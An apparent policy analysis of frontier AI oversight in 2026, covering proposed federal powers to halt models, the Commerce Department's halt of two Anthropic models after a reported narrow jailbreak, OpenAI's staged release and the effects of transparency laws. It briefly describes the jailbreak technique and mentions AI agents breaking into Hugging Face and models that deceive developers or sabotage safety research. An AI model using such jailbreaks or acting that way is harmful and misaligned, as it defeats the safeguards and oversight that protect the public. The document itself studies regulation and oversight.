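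This looks like the best sequence for a real emergency because it stops the model at once and lets the official who issued the order judge it for at most three days. The blueprint would also let officials order specific safeguards, and would cover training, internal use and release. But it leaves important details to whoever writes the statute, including how long a court would have to rule.

ARI would also require developers to write the conditions for stopping development or deployment into their safety frameworks. If a developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, ARI says further development or deployment should halt until they resolved the dispute. This rule is much stronger than the emergency power, because a regulator could stop a model by disputing a safeguard, without showing that anything severe was about to happen. For that model, the rule would be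 close to licensing.

### The Senate draft and other bills

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar began negotiating a different kind of law. Stan, citing Reuters, reported that their draft would let the government block a release, subject to challenge in federal court. It would also impose a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The senators were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

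Cruz said the aim was to deal with catastrophic risks from "biological or nuclear threats". Read literally, that would leave out cyberattacks and loss of control. The omission of cyberattacks is odd, because a cyberattack by AI agents had prompted lawmakers to act in July.

| | FRONTIER Act, July text | EU AI Act, Article 93 | Anthropic's draft | ARI's blueprint | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
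| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | European Commission | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Senior officials, then a court | The federal government; details unsettled |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | Withdrawal is necessary and appropriate | Imminent threat of 50 deaths or severe injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Present or imminent severe harm | Model judged unsafe |
| Proof | Preliminary determination, then "adequate evidence" at a hearing | No specific standard for withdrawal | Not reported | Substantial evidence | Unsettled |
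| Stages covered | Training, internal use and release | Models on the market | Release and use | Training, internal use and release | Release |
| Duration | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No fixed limit | Not reported | 72 hours, or longer if officials go to court | Unsettled |
| Court review | Only after a final order | After the decision | Before any halt | Officials must petition within 72 hours | After the decision |

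The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Its most useful feature is the duty to keep the technical means of slowing or shutting down a system, which is missing from section 8 of the FRONTIER Act. The two bills would clash if Congress passed both unchanged, because section 8 would invalidate any other federal power to halt a model for imminent catastrophic risk unless the law creating that power expressly referred to section 8.

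An older Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would require testing before release, which is closer to licensing than to an emergency power. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models to a program inside the Department of Energy.

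Two newer proposals go further than any of these. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act a full licensing regime and think it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use, and would let the Secretary of Commerce block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

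The SAFE draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, limit the resources that go into building them, and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Unlike a halt under section 8, which applies to one model that already looks dangerous, this power could slow a whole line of research before a dangerous model existed, so the evidence for using it would be more speculative.

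### The bargain over state laws

H.R. 9925 would subject developers to a power to halt models that no state has enacted, but in exchange it would give them one national set of rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Obernolte's office promoted it as a way to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations".

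In June the two had released a discussion draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The July bill overrode a narrower range of state laws and added the power to halt a model, but removed the override's end date.

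Section 9 of the July text would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits, or incident reports. The section-by-section summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. Those states might argue that their obligations aren't "new", since their laws would predate the federal one. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children, set rules for their own purchases, and pass general laws that don't single out AI developers.

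The bill's override of state laws covers more models than the federal duties that would replace those laws. The override protects the developer of any AI model, but the duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A small but dangerous model could therefore be subject to neither the state laws nor the federal duties. The Under Secretary could only widen this gap, because the bill allows that official to raise the computing threshold but not to lower it.

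Section 9 also does not make the override depend on the federal rules surviving. If a court struck down the federal disclosure duties, perhaps on free speech grounds, developers could argue that states still had no right to impose their own.

The July bill might not prevent a state from creating its own power to halt. It would override any state requirement, aimed at reducing catastrophic risk, that a developer obtain approval before release, which would rule out state licensing. But it might not override a ban on unreasonably risky releases, like the one New York removed from the RAISE Act, because such a ban requires no disclosure, audit or incident report. The clause that makes section 8 the exclusive route also binds only federal officials. A developer would surely argue that the ban conflicted with the federal scheme, and a court might agree.

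Anthropic's June framework was cautious about this trade. It recommended that Congress override state laws only if the federal regime was at least as strong as the framework's own strongest measures, and only for the specific functions Congress had chosen to take over. It also recommended that judges resolve any ambiguity in favor of the states. The company's October draft would override some state laws on the same three subjects as the July bill. Democrats had resisted that idea, according to The News International, which cited Politico's reporting.

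ARI's blueprint offers a simpler way to spare developers from duplicate paperwork. Complying with federal law would satisfy a state requirement that covered the same conduct, provided that the federal rule was at least as protective. States could still demand more, so a weak federal regulator wouldn't leave the public unprotected.

By December the bargain had largely broken down. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE draft would all leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a "remarkable shift" in what is politically acceptable. Illinois's outside audits, which the July bill would have ended, might therefore survive. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan said they were still talking. If Republicans accepted the power to halt mainly in return for national rules, a bill without those rules may be harder to pass.

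### Where the proposals stand

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | In House committees since July; Trahan has published a revised version without Obernolte |
| SAFE AI Act | Bipartisan discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | New Senate bill from Adam Schiff |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | No public text; talks had stalled by late September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill from July; not enacted |
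| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senate bill from 2025; not enacted |
| Anthropic's draft | With lawmakers since October |
| ARI's blueprint | Policy proposal without statutory text |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

The Senate talks had once looked the most promising. Semafor reported the view that the senators' bill was the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027, and that they might introduce it within a week or so. But by 29 September it was unclear whether they could introduce anything before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Hashim and colleagues did not include the bill among the three serious frontier AI bills they counted on 4 December.

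Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 expires with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. If the SAFE draft became law, the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures, which would supply much of the evidence for those orders, would not take effect for 18 months.

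## What happened when the US government stopped two models in June 2026?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models out of use for up to 18 days. Congress had passed no law that let officials halt a frontier model, so the department relied on export controls, the rules that keep sensitive American technology away from foreign rivals. By August the White House had also persuaded OpenAI to delay a public release and had written a secret framework for reviewing new models.

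### An order against licensing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a White House ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that would let a developer give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

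One section of the order stated that nothing in it authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer applied only to that section, and a later clause preserved every power that agencies already had by law, including Commerce's power over exports.

### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work.

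At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. It required a license before the company gave any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The rule applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NewsTimes (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so that night it disabled both models for everyone, including the American partners who were using Mythos 5 to find and fix security flaws.

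The government did not publish the letter or its reasons. The fullest explanation came from an unnamed administration official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* on the shutdown. The official said the administration was alarmed by another company's claim that it could jailbreak Mythos, or get around its safeguards. Officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

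These reasons call for different remedies. A developer can fix a jailbreak, or at least make it harder to use. But if the problem was that government computers weren't ready for a model this good at hacking, better safeguards on Fable 5 might not have been enough, and the same reasoning would apply to any equally capable model from another company.

Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), writing that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. It had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The statement did not mention any request to pause the release.

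Anthropic later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Amazon and the government had the same report and could easily have exposed a false claim.

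The company's broader objection was that applying this standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The company is right if any narrow jailbreak justifies a recall, because every safeguard in use has narrow jailbreaks. But the government may have had a more limited rule in mind, such as recalling a jailbroken model only if the underlying model can hack as well as Mythos, which would have stopped very few models. Officials never stated their standard, so nobody outside the government could tell which one they had applied.

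### Using export law to stop a model

The order probably rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security. The law lets the Commerce Department tell a single company privately, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a license. The department has often sent these letters to companies that export chips or chipmaking equipment to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

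Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". Commerce seems to have reasoned that using a model counts as receiving the technology. But a customer who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer, not a copy of the model. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review doubts that Commerce's theory fits the rules, partly because the Commerce bureau that runs export controls had earlier held that potential access to technology does not amount to its release. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Anthropic complied and negotiated, which left the legal question open.

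The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one, S&P Global (2026) reported. So a single department could take a widely used product off the market without consulting the agencies that knew most about cyberattacks.

Export controls were also poorly suited to the danger, because they depend on who the user is and a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have obeyed the letter and left the alleged flaw exploitable by every American user.

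### What Anthropic agreed to

The Commerce Department lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations without a license. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he referred to "significant progress" and to a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not explain what that meant. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and customers began to regain access to Fable 5 the next day.

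In exchange, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). In its own, more detailed list of commitments, Anthropic promised officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. It also promised to notify officials of serious jailbreaks, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work toward a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic was already doing some of this work, so it is hard to tell how much the government gained by stopping the models.

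Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, tested the old and new safeguards, and according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards in place when the department forced the model offline.

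None of the published terms concerned nationality, the only subject of the original letter. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to address foreign access. The most likely explanation is that officials cared about the safeguards and used export law because it was the quickest way to get the company to negotiate.

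### OpenAI's limited preview

When OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked the company to limit the launch to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that officials had intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

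OpenAI thought the danger was lower. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that in tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. The company therefore placed it below the "critical" level in its safety framework. It still agreed to the request and, on 26 June, opened a limited preview to about 20 companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder. OpenAI wrote publicly that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others.

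CAISI then ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", and the company released the models to the public two days later. Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*, reported that Altman did not say what the changes were. Altman thought government testing was good as long as it was "understandable, fair and quick".

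The process was quick, as the limited preview lasted only 13 days. It is much harder to judge whether the process was fair or made the model safer, because neither side published the test results or the changes.

### The framework that nobody may photograph

The White House finished its voluntary framework by the deadline at the start of August and decided not to publish it. The executive order made the hacking benchmark secret, but not the framework. An official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

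Companies at a White House meeting on 4 August saw the final text but could not scan or photograph it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that they were essentially relying on memory and still had questions about how to start a review and who would conduct it. One source summed up the definition of a covered model as the government telling developers "you know what I mean". Companies that weren't at the meeting knew even less, and Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported worries that they might not volunteer for a process they couldn't read about.

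Some of the framework's contents leaked. On 4 August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either term. During a review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to public release rather than early ones.

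Those choices leave two large gaps. The framework excludes open models, which most need a check before release because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. The preference for nearly finished versions also leaves out much of what happens inside a company. For example, the unreleased research model that OpenAI was testing when its agents broke into Hugging Face might never have come up for review.

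*白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reported that five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August meeting to ask for its evaluation criteria and the basis for the controls on Anthropic. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Later that month, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a joint commitment with the White House on internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

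### Was this licensing without a statute?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, made the fullest case that the government had created a licensing regime. His *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the government's steps amounted to one together, though no single step did. He wrote that the government was deciding which standards a model had to meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it, and that after what happened to Anthropic, any request to another developer carried an implicit threat. He conceded that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Dean Ball, who briefly advised the Trump administration on AI, also described an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules.

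The White House rejected the description. An official told Axios that no permission for GPT-5.6 "is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies" (*Scoop*, 2026). The official pointed to the disclaimer in the June order. OpenAI also called its limited preview voluntary and a temporary step until the framework was ready. A more practical defense is that Congress had given officials no better way to deal with what they believed was a new kind of hacking tool.

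The word "licensing" is accurate for Anthropic, which for up to 18 days needed a license to let foreigners use its models. Because it had no way to identify foreign users, it couldn't offer the models to anyone. The phrase "without a statute" is less exact, because Commerce relied on a statute, though Congress didn't write it to decide which AI models are safe to release.

OpenAI's case is closer to what the critics have in mind. The company was legally free to launch GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but few companies would have risked it. Two weeks earlier, a competitor had lost its best models within hours, after reportedly refusing a request to hold them back. Lutnick also wrote on 30 June that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", which is hard to reconcile with the official's denial.

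### How a statutory halt would have differed

The closest comparison is section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, as House members introduced it in July.

| | The June directive | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | None specified in the letter; an unnamed official spoke to Axios | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk; the Secretary publishes final orders, but need not publish provisional ones |
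| Evidence | Verbal, by Anthropic's account | The developer receives everything the Secretary relied on at a hearing |
| Duration | "Until further notice"; 18 days in practice | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
| Appeal | None offered; Anthropic negotiated | A hearing within 30 days of a request, then a court after a final order |

The June halt would have fitted well within the first 45 days of the bill's process, although the bill looks much better on paper. Commerce could have issued an unpublished provisional order and lifted it before having to decide a hearing or show its evidence to a court. The company would probably have negotiated anyway.

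The biggest change would have been to the finding Commerce needed at the start. Lutnick would have had to state in writing that Fable 5 presented an imminent risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage. A technique that exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities would hardly support that finding, unless the government had evidence it never showed Anthropic. Under ARI's proposal, officials would also have had to bring their evidence to a court within 72 hours, and under Anthropic's draft bill they would have had to convince a judge first.

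The case shows that a halt can take effect quickly when a developer runs the model on servers it controls or can cut off. We can't tell from it whether the halt prevented any harm. Nobody has publicly tied an attack to the Amazon technique, but that would be true whether the controls stopped an attack or none was coming. The motive for the order is also uncertain. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon since February, and *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that some observers saw the order as further punishment. The request to OpenAI two weeks later makes it less likely that punishment was the whole explanation.

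### The part that disclosure played

Anthropic had told the government far more about Fable 5 than any state law required. In the weeks before launch, US officials, the UK's AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break its safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once. At launch, Anthropic warned that perfect protection was probably impossible and that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

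Anthropic had warned publicly that failures like the narrow jailbreak in Amazon's report should be expected. The warning did not prevent the halt, and the company's earlier statements may have encouraged it. In April it had argued that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus remarked, in Kahn's report, that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

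Mandatory incident reporting would not have helped either. The discovery by Amazon's researchers involved no injury, no theft of model weights and no deception of the developer by the model, so SB 53 did not require the developer to report it.

Testing and disclosure were more useful for ending the halt. CAISI already worked with Anthropic on pre-release tests, and within three weeks it could examine both sets of safeguards. Anthropic could also compare Fable 5 with rival models because they were publicly available.

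No disclosure rule set out how serious a jailbreak must be before a model should come off the market. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if Haiku 4.5 could do the same work. Officials might have scored it differently, but they would have had to explain why.

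## Have transparency rules changed what AI developers do?

Since the disclosure rules took effect, AI developers have published more safety documents, and longer ones. It is doubtful whether the documents are better, and there is hardly any evidence that the rules have made companies behave more safely. A company can lengthen its safety framework without making any threshold more precise, and describe its tests in detail without ever delaying a release because of them.

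The record is also short. By early December 2026, SB 53 had applied for eleven months. The EU's duties had applied for sixteen, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, so for the first year companies followed the Code of Practice largely because they chose to.

### What would count as an effect

A rule has an effect if it leads a company to do something it would not have done otherwise. Anthropic and OpenAI published system cards for years before any statute required one, so a new system card from either company in 2026 is not evidence that SB 53 changed what it does.

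Most of the available numbers are before-and-after comparisons, which can't separate the effect of the law from everything else that happened in 2026. For example, the developers' models became much better at hacking in the same period, which gave them other reasons to write about risk. The ideal study would compare similar companies inside and outside the law, before and after it took effect, but there are only a handful of leading American developers, and they came under the Californian and European rules within months of each other. Details such as a company document whose wording matches a statute can be more convincing.

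### More documents

In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic issued a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its main safety policy. Zhu (2026) notes in *Silent Revision* that the framework's promise to justify any material update within 30 days follows the statute almost word for word. Anthropic probably would not have written that promise without the law.

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced what happened to each commitment in twelve revisions. The six revisions that companies finished before SB 53 took effect added 52 commitments in total. The six since then have added 121, though nearly half of those are in Meta's second framework.

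The law probably did less to create frameworks, because the large American developers already had them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found in July that five of nine leading companies had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had not, although Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) had voluntarily committed to do so in Seoul two years earlier.

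In the summer of 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Signing was a poor predictor of what a company would publish. Meta later added more commitments to its framework than any other developer in Zhu's study, while Mistral had no public framework. Mistral might have filed one privately with the AI Office, where outside researchers counting documents would miss it.

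The longest-running measure of openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives a company one point for each kind of information it discloses, out of a possible 100. These include training data, computing power, risk tests and how people use the model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported the third round.

| Round | Companies scored | Average score | Where the information came from |
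|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Public documents |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports that companies prepared for the index |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | Company reports, and the researchers' own searches for six companies |

The rise and fall in scores overstate the real change, because the 2025 round used new questions and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Stanford HAI, the university institute that reported the results, cautions readers about the changed criteria. Still, Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and OpenAI's fell by 14 points, and some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to disclose. Wan and colleagues published their results just before SB 53 took effect, so the scores are mainly useful as a baseline for measuring the effects of the state laws.

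Companies that had signed the EU Code scored slightly higher than those that hadn't. The difference came mostly from information about how models are used, such as usage policies, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. Companies that were already fairly open may also have been more willing to sign.

The 2024 round is more encouraging for supporters of disclosure rules. When the researchers asked every company to submit a report, the companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. They could have published it earlier, but did so only after they were all asked the same questions. Legislators can require companies to answer such questions every year, including companies that would rather not.

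### Better documents

The Safety Index is meant to assess quality as well as openness. A panel of seven experts graded the nine companies in six areas, using evidence from before 3 June 2026. Each company's overall score runs from 0 to 4.3, like an American grade average. Seven of the companies also appeared in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) the previous summer.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
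|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 |

The average for these seven rose only from 1.40 to 1.47. If SB 53 had driven the scores, American companies should have improved more than Chinese ones. Instead, Z.ai, which is Chinese and has no published framework, gained as much as Meta, and xAI's score fell by nearly half. The scores are a rough measure, though. The panel and some indicators changed between rounds, experts weighted the evidence as they saw fit, and the institute campaigns for much stricter limits on AI.

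The panel's written criticisms are more informative than its grades. Its best grade for a safety framework was a B-, for Anthropic, followed by a C+ for OpenAI. Reviewers complained that thresholds were rarely quantitative, so outsiders couldn't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. Almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. None had run a controlled experiment on how much its flagship model would help people cause harm. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, and it finished that testing only after its own staff had used the model widely for a period.

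Wan and colleagues had found much the same six months earlier. Companies published plenty of test results, but not in enough detail for anyone else to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, which matters because a model may score well on questions it has already seen.

Zhu tested whether companies' explanations of their revisions let a reader see what had changed. In eight revisions for which the company published some account, 64% of material changes were "silent", meaning that a reader of the account could not have identified both the change and its direction. For 30%, the account didn't even mention the general subject. Changes that weakened a commitment were silent more often (70%) than changes that strengthened one (52%).

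SB 53's duty to justify changes has not visibly reduced the share of changes that companies make silently. That share was 60% in three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in five revisions after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made things worse, but they illustrate a gap in it. A company can explain at length why it rewrote its framework without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction, which they could do by publishing a marked-up copy. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions.

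Zhu's numbers need some caution because Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and no second person coded the documents. The models' coding often differed from Zhu's on whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. On a sample of fifty commitments, coding by two other models gave a silent share of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% in Zhu's own coding, so the broad result doesn't depend on who did the coding.

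xAI published no account of any of the four revisions Zhu traced. The latest, in June 2026, made 44 material changes. Zhu doesn't allege that this broke the law, but if xAI counts as a large developer, California's Attorney General could reasonably ask where its justification is.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, along with the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026). The model was the first that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. That rating was supposed to trigger special safeguards against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities.

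The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards that its own framework required. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so such a release would have broken the law little more than a month after it took effect. OpenAI disputed the allegation, and *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports both sides.

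OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have that ability. The company admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said the system card had clarified it. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment.

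The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and saw no ambiguity.

The critics have the better argument on timing. SB 53 makes it easy to change a framework, and OpenAI could have published a corrected version with a short justification. Instead, it explained the clause in a document released with the model, so outsiders couldn't object beforehand. OpenAI may be right that it never intended the safeguards to apply to such a model. But a rule constrains a company only weakly if the company can interpret it after the fact, using a quantity it can't measure well.

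The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the meaning of the clause remains unresolved in the public record. A ruling on OpenAI's conduct would have shown every developer whether ambiguity is a defense. If it was not, they would all have had a reason to write more carefully.

SB 53 had some effect here even without a ruling, because it let a small watchdog group turn a quarrel about corporate policy into a legal question by comparing two public documents. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted that enforcement would happen this way, relying on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, because the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. That can work when both the promise and the alleged breach are public, but it would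 have failed if the dispute had been about a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

### Have promises become vaguer?

Zhu's data can be used to test roughly whether companies write vaguer promises when they are liable for breaking them. In the twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
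|---|---|---|---|
| **Before SB 53 took effect** | | | |
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| **After SB 53 took effect** | | | |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

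Companies were weakening their frameworks well before they could be fined for breaking them. Across all twelve revisions, the share of changes that weakened a framework was 78% before SB 53 took effect and 72% afterwards. Excluding Anthropic, whose revisions were the largest, it fell from 75% to 60%. These figures show no sign that legal liability sped up the weakening, but they don't rule it out, because companies could anticipate the law and may have loosened their promises in advance.

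Counting clauses gives every change equal weight, but some matter far more than others. Google DeepMind once set a threshold at AI that substantially accelerated research, for example to twice its 2020–2024 pace. The new version refers only to "historical rates" and gives no number, although the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Critics worry about this kind of vagueness, but DeepMind made the change before SB 53 took effect.

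The Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. This is the most important retreat because these pledges are the closest voluntary equivalent to a legal power to halt.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, is the clearest case. Earlier versions committed the company to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced that with a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors were doing. Anthropic said that stopping alone while less careful developers carried on could make the world less safe. One of the Index's reviewers thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

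Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments, but this revision was one of two for which it published no marked-up copy. By Zhu's count, readers could not have identified 58 of the 86 material changes from the explanation. For example, it didn't mention that Anthropic had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

The new policy weakened some commitments, but it also provides for outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. METR's critical review in October shows that such reviews can be useful. Anthropic also moved its commitments on security audits into its separate compliance document. Zhu groups such moves with the weakened commitments, but if the compliance document is the one that California can enforce, the move may have made these commitments firmer. However, Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions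 of that document, so outsiders can't check how its wording has changed.

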